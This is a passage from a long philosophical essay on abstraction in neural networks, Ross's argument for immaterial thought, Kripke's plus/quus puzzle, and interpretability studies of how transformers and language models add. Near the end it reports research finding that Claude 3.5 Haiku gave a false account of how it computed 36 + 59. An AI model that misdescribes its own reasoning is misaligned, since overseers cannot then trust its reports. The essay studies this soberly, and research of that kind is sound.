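| After the filter | 0 1 0 0 0 −1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| After rectification | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| After pooling | 1 0 | 1 0 |

The two rows of pixels differ in two places, but the layer gives the same output for both. If the band moves another pixel to the right, the output changes to 0 1, so one layer tolerates only small shifts. Pooling those two numbers again would give 1 in all three cases.

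In a real network the filters are small grids that slide over the whole picture, each layer has many of them, and training sets their weights. Pooling across filters that respond to edges at different tilts can discard the tilt as well as the position. The next layer's filters work on the pooled results, so they can respond to two edges that meet in a corner, and later ones to arrangements of corners. A last stage draws the boundaries between categories. Kunihiko Fukushima built a network of this type in 1979, taking the idea from cells in the cat's brain. Some of those cells respond to an edge in one place, and others to the same edge anywhere nearby. (Neuroscientists have since revised the story of how these cells are wired, as Buckner acknowledges.)

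Pooling has to be gradual. If the first layer discarded all information about position, a triangle would produce the same output as the same three lines scattered over the page. A triangle can be anywhere on the page, but its sides have to be in the right positions relative to one another.

Buckner claims that convolutional networks make this practicable, not that only they could do it, since a three-layer network with enough units can approximate any continuous function. He cites a textbook calculation in which convolution makes detecting edges roughly 60,000 times more efficient. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that no program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images. By 2018 several convolutional networks could label chairs in cluttered photographs with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy, in a test where chairs were the hardest of the twenty categories.

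### A reply to Berkeley and Hume

Berkeley's objection assumes that a general idea would be a picture that its owner could inspect. Buckner proposes that it is a region of the transformed space, which nobody can inspect by looking inward. Equilateral and scalene triangles are different points in this region. The region includes every kind of triangle but is not itself a triangle, and this is one consistent way to read Locke's "all and none".

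The table also suggests a flaw in Hume's argument about the line. Every edge in a picture must have a definite position, but the output 1 0 records only that there is an edge on the left, not which of three places it is in. A record can leave out a property that the thing itself must have, as Aquinas had already said about the colour of an apple.

Buckner proposes producing Hume's missing examples by running the transformations backwards, from the region to a particular picture. Networks had already generated new and plausible chairs, seen from a range of angles. They can't just undo each step, because the output 1 0 doesn't determine where the edge was, so they need extra assumptions or a separately trained part to fill in the detail. Buckner also cites a finding by Hong and colleagues (2016) that information about nuisance variables was easiest to recover from the deepest layers. This helps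 with generating examples, but it fits badly with the idea that abstraction leaves things out, because a network whose deep layers still hold a chair's position and size has reorganised that information more than removed it.

This is a good answer to Berkeley, but it explains less than one might expect from the word "abstraction". Buckner explains how an individual comes to sort things. He explicitly sets aside concepts in the logician Gottlob Frege's sense, which people share and which have an objective standard of correct use. He also leaves open whether such a network could discover properties like number or logical validity without additional mechanisms. A defender of the difference-in-kind view could accept his whole account and say that it describes only how phantasms are organised.

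### Similar in what respect?

Around 1900, the philosopher Edmund Husserl argued that no theory can derive universals from similarities, because similarity itself depends on universals. In *Can Deep CNNs Avoid Infinite Regress/Circularity in Content Constitution?*, Lopes (2023) uses this argument against convolutional networks.

A red triangle resembles a red square in colour and a green triangle in shape. We can't say which two belong together until we specify the respect in which they should be alike. If that respect is triangular shape, it is the universal that the theory was supposed to explain.

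An empiricist might reply that the respect in which things are similar is itself a matter of similarity, so that "triangular" just means belonging to a certain group of similar things. But everything belongs to many such groups, and something has to distinguish them. If that is a similarity between groups, the same question arises about the new similarity, and so on without end. Husserl thought that only the kind itself, given beforehand, could stop the regress. Lopes finds the same thought in Jerry Fodor, who pointed out that we need the notion of sameness of content to explain what it is for two concepts to be similar in content, but we don't need similarity to explain sameness.

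Lopes attributes the problem to pooling, which a standard textbook describes as replacing values with a "summary statistic" of nearby ones. On Lopes's reading, this produces an amalgam of similarities, and each further layer only combines these amalgams, so no number of layers can take the network from "triangle-like" to "triangle".

This doesn't seem to describe pooling correctly. Two different rows in the table produce exactly the same output, which is more than a high degree of similarity. The layer performs one calculation on whatever comes in, without comparing the rows with each other or with anything stored. A sieve likewise sorts pebbles by size without comparing them or having a concept of size. Lopes could answer that a sieve doesn't mean anything by its sorting, and that two identical outputs needn't have any content. That demand for an account of meaning is fair, but the regress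 of comparisons no longer supports it.

### Labels, goals and loss functions

The sieve sorts by size because somebody made the holes, and training plays the same role in a network. Suppose we describe each figure by two numbers. The first is 1 for red and 0 for green, and the second is 1 for three corners and 0 for four. The red triangle is then (1,1), the red square (1,0) and the green triangle (0,1). The red triangle is exactly 1 away from both of the others, so Husserl is right that the numbers alone give no reason to group it by colour rather than by shape.

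Now suppose the labels put the two triangles together. Training can lower the error by shrinking the weight on the first number. When that weight reaches 0, both triangles land on (0,1) and the square on (0,0). If the labels go by colour instead, the other weight shrinks. The network doesn't have to consult a concept of shape before it can sort by shape. (A real network also has to construct numbers like these from pixels, but it does so under the same pressure to lower the error.)

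This stops the regress, because the chain of comparisons ends in a procedure that isn't a comparison of concepts. It is less convincing against the charge of circularity, since the labels came from people who could already tell a triangle from a square. Brooks complained that AI researchers performed the abstraction themselves and left their programs little to do but search. A milder version of his complaint applies to labelled photographs, because people identify which pictures contain a chair, though the network must still find a way to recognize one. If Husserl asked what unites those pictures, the first answer would be that people had given them the same label.

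Learners whose goal includes no categories make a better test. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and its only feedback was who had won. Expert players explain their moves in terms of "influence" and "stability", but nobody labeled any position with those words. If the program's internal states came to track influence, the concept wasn't built into the loss function, the formula that measures the error.

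Buckner thinks that AlphaGo Zero's predecessor, AlphaGo, did pick up such abstractions. Even with its search through future moves switched off, AlphaGo beat Pachi, a program that simulates more than 100,000 games per turn, 85 per cent of the time. Its networks, which unlike AlphaGo Zero's had also learned from human games, had clearly found something useful in the positions themselves. But the win rate doesn't show whether this was influence or some other property that helps win games.

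### Learning without labels

An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input into a short code and rebuild the input from that code. It needs no labels because the error is the difference between the original and the copy. Lopes thinks this worsens the problem by adding another similarity.

The more serious problem is how to measure the difference. Pixel by pixel, the two rows in the table disagree in two places out of seven. A code that ignored position would therefore produce bad copies, and training would push the network to keep the positional information that pooling discards. Engineers can avoid this by training a network to give the same output for a picture and for a shifted or recoloured copy of it. This also works without labels, but the engineers have decided that position and colour don't matter. A network trained on recoloured copies would learn to ignore the colour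 differences it needs to recognise "red".

Language models also learn without labels, by predicting the next token. But the people who wrote their training text mostly used the word "triangle" for triangles, so the data already reflects a good deal of human classification, whatever the models' internal states represent.

Unlabelled training therefore answers one version of Husserl's charge. A network can be trained to rebuild its input without any reference to triangles, so if it learned to pick them out, it wouldn't have needed the concept of a triangle to get started. Husserl is right on a broader version, because a learner can't generalise unless it treats some similarities between examples as more important than others.

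Buckner (2023) accepts the broader point in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*. He holds that the mind starts without concepts but with general-purpose ways of transforming sensory input. In a 2017 debate with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, the psychologist Gary Marcus objected that these networks have innate knowledge, because their design assumes that position is usually irrelevant. Buckner replies that this assumption is far weaker than Euclidean geometry and applies well beyond pictures. His reply seems right, because a learner could be inclined to ignore position without having the concept of a triangle or being able to tell a triangle from a square.

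### Sorting, counting and combining

Lopes's second demand comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Quine thought that small children first use "dog" much as adults use "water", for more of the same. They talk about individuals of a kind only when they master "another dog", "the same dog" and "every dog", which Quine called the apparatus of identity and quantification. Lopes argues that a convolutional network remains at the earlier stage, however well it recognises things, and borrows an example from Marcus and Ernest Davis. A network can learn to recognise photographs of the baseball player Derek Jeter as a category of similar pictures without representing that they all show one man.

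This is a strong point about image classifiers. The geometer learns that *every* triangle in a semicircle has a right angle, and a classifier has no output that amounts to "every". Lopes would add a second system, a language of thought with symbols for kinds. The statistical system triggers a symbol once it gets close enough to a kind, and the symbol then "locks", in Fodor's term, to triangularity. But if all the examples were red, Lopes's proposal doesn't explain why the symbol would lock to triangles and not to red triangles, which was equally unexplained for the network.

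In his book, Buckner looks for the missing abilities in additional networks instead of symbols. He draws on Locke for perception, the medieval philosopher Ibn Sina for memory, Hume for imagination, William James for attention, and Adam Smith and Sophie de Grouchy for empathy. For each faculty, he looks for a type of network that could perform it using general-purpose learning. Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in their *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, object that his proposal is too imprecise to yield predictions. They also note that he hardly discusses statistical learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can learn from examples. The omission matters for Husserl's question because statistical learning theory is where one would look for an exact account of how examples and built-in assumptions together determine what a learner picks out.

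*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, a commentary by one of Buckner's fellow speakers at a 2024 discussion of the book, criticizes his account of imagination. Hume thought imagination both moves us from one idea to the next and combines old ideas in new ways. Buckner proposes that the first job could be done by generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce new images of a category. The critic replies that Fodor had asked how the thought of a bell leads to the thought of food, whereas these networks go from bells in general to a picture of some bell. This is a good objection, but it doesn't affect Buckner's answer to Hume's problem about examples, because there the thinker needs a picture of some bell.

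The commentary relies on tests of how well networks combine ideas. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, scored above 92 per cent on descriptions like "red cube". It scored about 31 per cent on new combinations of two objects, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and zero on descriptions like "cube behind cylinder". People judged that only 22 per cent of pictures by the image generator DALL-E 2 matched descriptions of how two things were related. These results are for models from 2021 and 2022, and they don't establish a limit on networks in general.

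The critic has another argument, which would apply even to better models. Buckner wants to explain how people abstract and combine ideas, so his networks should learn from roughly the kind of experience people have. If engineers keep adjusting the training pictures until a network combines "cube" and "behind" correctly, its success won't explain how a child does it. But the network could still be combining concepts, since it might have them without having learned them the way children do.

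## Can any physical process carry out a definite abstract rule?

Any learner, human or artificial, has met only finitely many cases, and finitely many cases always fit more than one rule. Suppose a machine gives 2, 4 and 6 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. It may be doubling, but its answers also fit the rule

$$2n + (n-1)(n-2)(n-3)$$

because everything after $2n$ comes to zero for those three inputs. At 4, doubling gives 8 and the rival rule gives 14. If the machine answers 8, we can multiply the last part by $(n-4)$ and get a new rival, and so on for as long as the machine runs.

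The American philosopher James Ross built an argument about the mind on this fact. Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, claims that physical processes never escape the ambiguity and that thought does. In outline:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

Formal thinking, such as adding, squaring or drawing logical inferences, is determinate if it has one definite form and no form incompatible with it. Determinacy in this sense is unrelated to determinism, the idea that causes fix everything that happens.

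### Plus and quus

Ross's main example comes from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" you have always meant quus, an operation that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, you should have answered 5. Every sum you had done before fits both addition and quus. If you have added larger numbers, the sceptic can choose a higher threshold.

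The sceptic accepts arithmetic and trusts your memory, but she asks which fact about you made 125 the right answer to the question as you understood it. Saying to yourself "I mean plus, not quus" doesn't help, since she can ask what you meant by those words. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein*, she concludes that no fact about a speaker's behaviour, mind or social life settles what the speaker means.

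The same trick works on any general concept. A figure is a "triquare" if it is either a triangle smaller than the solar system or a square at least that large. Every triangle anyone has ever drawn is also a triquare. Ross thinks all thought, not just arithmetic, is general in a way that raises this problem, although he admits this is harder to prove.

### Why Ross thinks calculators don't add

Ross argues that nothing in a calculator's gears or circuits rules out a function that gives ordinary sums for the next 10<sup>40</sup> years and, after that, one more than the sum.

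Even an infinite run may not settle which function a machine computes, because the run could include only even numbers, and two functions can agree on all of those but differ on some odd ones. A calculator that takes two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has only 10,000 possible pairs of inputs, but even if it gets them all right today, its answers also fit a rule that changes on Friday. Which rule a machine follows also depends on what it would have done in other circumstances, and no machine can do all of that in addition to what it actually does.

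Ross distinguishes adding from giving the right sums. A device that looked up each answer would give the right sums without adding. Someone who adds 11 and 11 is performing an operation that would have given 44 for 22 and 22, even if they never do another sum. Ross calls such an operation a pure function. It determines the result for every possible case, and he thinks the whole function is present each time someone uses it.

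Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about whether the machine adds, whereas Ross concludes that it doesn't add but only simulates addition and "adds the way puppets walk". He reasons that real adding excludes quadding and that nothing in the machine excludes quadding, so the machine neither adds nor quadds.

He thinks the functional view doesn't solve the problem. A mechanical calculator and an electronic one have no physical process in common, so a functionalist has to identify adding with an abstract function that both carry out. But their physical states don't determine which function that is.

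Ross moves very quickly from the claim that a machine's behavior fits both functions to the claim that it carries out neither. A short arc can be part of both a circle and a longer, wigglier curve, yet the arc itself is definite. In the same way, a machine might definitely add over the range of numbers it can handle. Ross would say that this isn't addition, because addition has no upper limit, but people have an upper limit too. He attributes theirs to accidents such as a short memory, which he compares to his own inability to reason in Portuguese. He needs a reason not to treat the limits set by a calculator's display and battery the same way.

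### Could it be that nobody adds?

A critic of Ross could say that people, too, only simulate addition. Ross calls the cost of this view "astronomical". We reason by modus ponens, going from "if p then q" and "p" to "q", because this form never leads from truth to falsehood. A thought that only came close to the form would carry no such guarantee, so the critic's own arguments would never be valid. The denial also undermines itself more directly, because to say that they only simulate addition, critics must have addition in mind rather than quaddition, and that is already a determinate thought.

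Kripke found in Wittgenstein a way of living with the sceptic's conclusion, which he called the sceptical solution. On this view no fact about Jones makes it true that she means addition by "plus". Other people may still say that she does, as long as her answers usually agree with theirs and her mistakes aren't bizarre. This is a useful practice, because it helps us find a grocer who will count out five apples as we would. (Kripke was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, and he endorsed neither the argument nor the solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* point out.)

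But a standard for when to say "Jones means addition" is itself a rule, so if there are no facts about which rule anyone follows, there is also no fact about which standard the community follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) develops this charge of incoherence in detail. The philosopher John Searle made the same point more briefly by asking how anyone knows that by "agreement" they don't mean "quagreement".

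Peter Dillard, a persistent critic of Ross, tried a version from W. V. Quine, on which you count as adding if your answers don't make other people stare or roll their eyes. Feser (2017) replies in *Revisiting Ross on the immateriality of thought* that such reactions are a poor guide to logic. Many people accept the invalid argument "If it's raining, the streets are wet; the streets are wet; so it's raining" but balk at valid arguments about green skies and flammable water.

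I think we should therefore accept that people sometimes mean addition and not quaddition.

Ross's premise is stronger than that, though. He holds that the form is wholly present in a single act of thinking, taken by itself, and the charge of self-defeat doesn't apply to someone who denies this. If what people mean depends partly on their history, their surroundings or other speakers, they can definitely mean addition and still consistently deny that any single episode in anyone's head settles what they mean.

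Brian Leftow similarly suggested that the brain together with its surroundings might contain information that the brain alone lacks. Feser answers that a brain plus its surroundings is just a bigger machine, and that the question about quus comes up again for that machine. This answer is fair only if physical processes really are indeterminate.

### Is the process indefinite, or only our knowledge of it?

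In *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), Dillard objected that Ross shows only that we can't tell from the physical evidence which function a process carries out, and that there might still be a fact about it. Feser replied in 2013 that Kripke's sceptic isn't talking about evidence, because Kripke says that even an omniscient God couldn't find such a fact. Feser is right about what the sceptic claims, but his reply doesn't show that the claim is true of machines.

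Dillard offered a better example in *Ross revisited* (2014). In mitosis, or ordinary cell division, each new nucleus gets a copy of the old chromosomes. Dillard invents "schmitosis", which is identical for some huge number of divisions and then produces entirely different chromosomes. Every division so far fits both descriptions, but it doesn't follow that there is no fact about whether cells undergo mitosis, or that something non-physical happens in them. Feser replied in 2017 that the example is irrelevant because Ross's argument is about meaning, and cell division has none.

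Feser's answer seems to conflict with Ross's paper, which is about physical processes in general. Ross says that even a falling body fits some function incompatible with the law of falling bodies just as well as it fits the law itself. If a cell can definitely undergo mitosis, it is hard to see why a calculator can't definitely go through a process that yields sums. Feser claims only that no physical process has a definite *meaning*. That is more plausible, but Ross's example of falling bodies doesn't support it.

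Feser also says that material things are indeterminate because they only approximate the ideal forms that mathematicians describe. But a wobbly circle still has one exact shape, even though that shape isn't a perfect circle. Ross grants that the physical world is in one way far more definite than thought. The thought that someone is knocking at the door leaves open countless details that are fixed in any actual knock. He also grants that benzene rings and carbon crystals are real structures, though he doesn't count them as pure functions because they involve particular kinds of matter.

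### Inside an adding circuit

Dillard pointed out that computer engineers can easily tell one kind of logic gate from another. A simple adding circuit shows how much this supports his argument. The circuit adds in binary, one column at a time. For each column, it takes the two digits and the carry from the previous column as inputs. It writes 1 if an odd number of these three inputs are 1, and carries 1 if at least two are. There are only eight possible combinations of inputs, so an engineer can check them all.

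In binary, 68 is 1000100 and 57 is 0111001. No column contains two 1s, so nothing is carried and the sum is 1111101, which is 125. A machine that quadded would need an extra mechanism to detect numbers of 57 or more and switch the output to 101, which is 5. An engineer can open the case and look for that mechanism without waiting for someone to enter a large number.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) applies the same idea to neural networks. A network that sorts cats from dogs may fit both a rule about ears and one about pupils, and the causal structure inside it could show which rule it uses. Researchers have looked for such structure in networks that add. A network's behaviour can also show which rule it learned. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) reports machines that learned a quus-like rule after training on short sums, and *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled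 Generalization* (2026) proposes tests for language models based on Kripke's puzzle.

Opening the case doesn't fully settle which rule a device carries out, because the wiring fixes the pattern of voltages but not what they stand for. For example, a gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high is an and-gate if high voltage stands for 1, but an or-gate if high voltage stands for 0.

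The circuit also has a limited number of columns. If it has eight and drops the final carry, 200 + 100 comes out as 44. This could be incorrect addition or correct arithmetic of the kind we do on a clock, but with 256 hours instead of 12.

The natural reply is that the machine would have given 300 if it hadn't run out of columns, and that a machine adds if it would give the sum when nothing goes wrong. Kripke attacked this reply in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, reconstructs from a transcript. He argued that malfunctioning isn't a physical property. A machine that prints 5 for 68 + 57 is malfunctioning if it is an adder but working correctly if it is a quadder. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, likewise argues that we can say what the machine would have done without a malfunction only if we already know its program. We can usually ask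 the designer what the program is, but we couldn't if the machine had fallen from the sky. The same is true of the brain, unless somebody designed it and told us what it was for.

### What people are disposed to say

Many philosophers say that you mean addition if you are disposed to answer with the sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three problems for this view. One is that some numbers are too large for anyone to take in, so nobody is disposed to add them. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though no glass will ever get there. But as Paul Boghossian pointed out, a glass on Alpha Centauri could be just like a glass on Earth, whereas someone who could add numbers of any size might need a brain as big as the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and we don't say she has the potential to do so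 now.

The adding circuit makes this problem smaller. Adding one column involves only eight cases, and ordinary people are disposed to handle all of them. Only the instruction to do the same in the next column extends the rule to infinitely many cases, though the sceptic can then ask what counts as "the same".

Another problem is explaining error. Suppose Smith always forgets to carry and says that 19 + 19 is 28. If dispositions fix meaning, Smith is correctly computing something other than addition. Jared Warren suggested in 2020 that only stable dispositions under normal conditions count, when the person isn't drunk, exhausted or hungover. Critics object that a clear-headed person might still mean something quus-like and be giving sums by mistake. Warren could answer that this assumes meaning is more than a stable disposition, which he denies. But Smith is a harder case for him, because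 Smith says 28 even when sober and well rested.

The remaining problem is that if you mean addition, that seems to determine what you *should* answer, whereas a disposition determines only what you will answer. Philosophers disagree about whether meaning involves this kind of "should".

### Natural rules and selected functions

David Lewis answered that adding counts as doing the same because it treats large numbers just as it treats small ones, and quadding doesn't. He thought that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that people mean the most natural thing that fits their use of a word. On his view, quadding is less natural than adding, "worse by a disjunction". Lewis also used naturalness to explain what makes something a law of nature, so he didn't invent it for this puzzle. Burgess compares Lewis's idea to a crystal that splits along its own planes however clumsily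 we tap it, but says his only response is an incredulous stare.

Boghossian objects that no obvious notion of naturalness covers both physical properties, such as being green, and mathematical functions. This is a serious gap in Lewis's proposal. A weaker objection is that we know what we mean without comparing how natural the candidates are. That may be true, but Lewis was explaining what makes it true that we mean addition, not how we know that we do.

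Thomists can't easily dismiss Lewis, because they already believe that things fall into real kinds and that triangles, unlike triquares, share a nature. If matter can have real natures, Thomists need a special reason to deny that a physical process can belong to one kind rather than another.

According to teleosemantics, what a state represents depends instead on its history, specifically on what evolution or learning selected it to do. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so a heart that stops is failing even though no one designed it. Burgess disagrees. He thinks Darwin removed any sense in which the heart is *for* something and left only what it does, and that the word "function" hides this difference because it can mean either a purpose or an activity. But defenders of teleosemantics can define failure by comparison with what earlier hearts did, without claiming that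 evolution intends anything.

They find it harder to explain how history could determine exactly one meaning. Feser borrows an example from Hilary Putnam, in which some structure in dogs' brains evolved because it helped them get meat. A dog will be just as happy with vegetable protein that looks, smells and tastes like meat. The history doesn't determine whether the structure represents meat or anything with that look, smell and taste. Training a network raises the same difficulty. If it learned from sums of small numbers, its training rewarded it equally for adding and for quadding them.

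Mechanism and history together may narrow down which function a network computes better than either does alone. The network's internal structure might distinguish plus from quus, which its training can't do, and a circuit's history might help us tell when it is failing, which we can't tell from its structure. Nobody has shown that the two together single out exactly one function, but Ross hasn't shown that they can't.

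Dillard also objected in 2011 that Ross's claim about physical processes is inconsistent with Ross's own Aristotelian view of nature. Aristotelians think that natural things are directed toward certain results, as a match is directed toward flame. If hearts and brains have purposes by nature, then malfunction is a real fact about them, and the comparison with a machine from the sky doesn't apply. Feser replies that a thing can be directed toward something without being directed toward exactly one thing, as the dog example shows. That is true, but his reply then depends heavily on examples like the dog.

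### A thought that just is its content

Even if no physical fact rules out quus, Ross still needs something immaterial that does. Kripke's sceptic considered feelings, mental images and inner instructions, and found that they rule out quus no better than gears do. Kripke also considered the proposal that meaning addition by "plus" is an irreducible mental state. He called this desperate, because such a state would still be a finite thing in a finite mind, and he didn't see why it couldn't have a quus-like interpretation too.

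Feser's answer relies on formal signs, which are supposed to have no nature apart from their meaning. Ink marks and mental images could have meant something else, and the sceptic's argument depends on this. Feser says a thought could not have, because it "just is its content." He thinks Kripke finds this mysterious only because Kripke expects meaning to reduce to something else, and even if it is mysterious, Feser prefers that to a contradiction.

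If there are formal signs, they stop the sceptic. But the proposal describes what a determinate thought must be like without explaining how anything comes to be like that. On this view, a thought about 68 and 57 is a case of adding by its very nature. A materialist could just as easily say that certain brain states are cases of adding by their nature. Feser would object that a brain state also has a weight and a temperature, so it isn't *only* a meaning. That distinguishes his proposal from the materialist's, but it doesn't explain how a thing that is only a meaning comes to mean addition.

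This needn't be fatal, since explanations have to end somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a family of views on which nobody can explain meaning in more basic terms. These views don't all favour an immaterial mind, because someone can think that meaning is impossible to define in physical terms and still think that a complete physical copy of our world would contain all the same meanings. Ross needs a stronger conclusion, about as strong as Boghossian's, which is that facts without any meaning in them can't fix facts about meaning. Boghossian argues for this from the problem of numbers too large to take in.

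### Brains as well as chips

If Ross's argument works, it proves that formal thinking is not *wholly* physical. Ross allows that thought may need a physical medium, as a gesture needs a bodily movement. He argues against the view that thoughts are nothing more than physical states or functions among them.

Therefore, neither a network nor a brain can add on its own. Like the argument from universality, this argument applies equally to neurons and transistors.

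Ross thinks that humans have something more because we can't coherently deny that we add, not because of anything he found in the brain. Each of us can apply this reasoning to ourselves, but we can't use it to establish whether anyone else adds. Dillard complained that Ross had left a gap between thinking and behaviour, and Feser answered that every theory of mind has trouble with other minds. Feser may be right, but Ross also says there is "no doubt" that what happens in a calculator is entirely physical. Most people will agree with him about calculators, but extending the claim to every possible network takes a separate argument, because on his account right answers never show that something is adding, and a purely physical description of a human brain would leave out the adding too.

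## What does a network do inside when it adds two numbers?

Engineers know what each part of a calculator's adding circuit does because people designed it, but nobody designs the steps a neural network uses to add. Training adjusts the network's weights until its answers come out right, so researchers have to examine its internal workings to learn how it gets them. They have now done this for several networks, so we can compare Ross's claim that machines only simulate addition with what happens inside machines that learned to add.

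### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, like hours on a clock, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. Each number was a separate token, with nothing to indicate its size. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs.

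The trained network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. An ordinary 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 is at 210. The network uses the cosine and sine of each angle, which on a clock face are the height above the centre and the distance to the right. Two rules from school trigonometry then give the position of the sum:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$$

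$$\sin(x+y) = \sin x \cos y + \cos x \sin y$$

The cosine and sine of 240 degrees are −0.5 and −0.866, and those of 210 degrees are −0.866 and −0.5. The first rule gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0, and the second gives 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. A point at height 0 and distance 1 to the right is at 3 o'clock, which is the correct answer to 8 + 7 on this clock.

To choose an answer, the network scores every candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer, 3, scores 1, while 4 scores 0.87 and 9 scores −1. With 113 hours, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart, so the nearest wrong answer would score 0.998, almost the same as the right one. The network widens this gap by using five circles, on which one hour covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times that angle. If the scores from all five were added with equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the next number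 up about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's output. The error grew much larger when they removed any one of the five frequencies, and fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything except those five.

### From memorising to calculating

The network didn't start out this way. Early in training, it got all the training pairs right but did badly on pairs it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on those unseen pairs jumped to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

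The change inside the network was more gradual than the jump in accuracy. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised its examples. The rotation mechanism then grew until about pass 9,400, with almost no effect on accuracy on unseen pairs. That accuracy jumped only afterwards, as the memorised answers faded. The cause seems to be weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training. Rotation needs smaller weights than a memorised table does, and networks trained without weight decay or something similar never made the jump.

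Ross distinguished adding from looking up each answer. This network first did something like looking up answers and later something like adding, and its answers to the training pairs were right throughout. Researchers can measure the physical difference between calculating and looking up, though Ross could still say that rotation only simulates addition.

The training pairs also fitted an enormous number of other functions, since they left the answers to the remaining 8,938 pairs open. The network learned the sums because small weights favour a mechanism that treats all pairs alike. David Lewis gave a similar explanation of why people mean plus and not quus, but he relied on objective naturalness, whereas this explanation relies on a training procedure that anyone can inspect.

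### What checking every case settles

A computer can check all 12,769 pairs, so a sceptic can't place the deviation at a pair nobody has tried. This is an advantage over Kripke's example, but it comes from choosing a finite function. The network has no token for 113 or any larger number. As with the two-digit calculator, checking every pair doesn't rule out a rule that changes on Friday.

The complete table doesn't settle what the tokens stand for either. If every token stood for twice its usual number on the 113-hour clock, all the answers would still be correct sums, because $2a + 2b = 2(a+b)$. The same is true if we multiply by any whole number from 1 to 112, so there are 112 ways of assigning numbers to tokens under which the network adds perfectly. If we assign the numbers at random, the same table will usually describe some other operation. No relabelling changes the pattern, which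 is that of steps round a circle with 113 places.

### Helices in language models

A language model learns arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, so it may not add the same way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98 per cent.

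They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, while others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 records the last digit, so 6, 16 and 26 share a place on it, and the one that repeats every 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave the model a sum with one number changed, then replaced the activation vector at that number with the helix's prediction for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they restored the entire original vector. Using a polynomial curve's prediction instead raised it by only 3.1.

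In GPT-J, the middle layers build a helix for the sum out of the helices for the two numbers, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the middle layers use the trigonometric rules above, but they couldn't isolate the step where the adding happens. The helix for the sum also explained less in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention a rival account by Nikankin and colleagues, in which models have no single algorithm for arithmetic and rely on many rules of thumb in particular neurons.

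Llama seems to use its addition mechanism, whatever it is, for more than sums. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), the model uses the same neurons to find the month six months after August. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 to February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses such findings to argue that we can be justified in saying a model understands. On its account, saying this means claiming that what we would find inside the model would justify our trust in it. This is a version of the functional view, and Ross would reject it no matter how well the circuits worked.

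### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They replaced parts of the model with features that are easier to interpret and followed the connections between them.

Researchers found that the network adds 36 and 59 along two paths. One approximates the sum, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other computes the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the network answers 95.

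When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The features active when it produced 95 showed no sign of this. They point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process. The false explanation is a good reason not to trust a model's account of what happens inside it, but a weaker reason to deny that the model adds, because the two paths do yield the sum.

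The feature for 6 plus 9 also turned up in places with no plus sign. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The year before the first volume ended in 9, so the year of volume 36 ends in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A memorised string of text wouldn't behave like that. The feature covers a whole class of cases, though a much smaller one than addition does. (These are selected successes. The method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it studies an imperfect copy of the model.)

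### Carrying in longer sums

Two-digit sums hardly test whether a network can carry through many columns. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) gave leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models already made errors at 20 digits. The exception was a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

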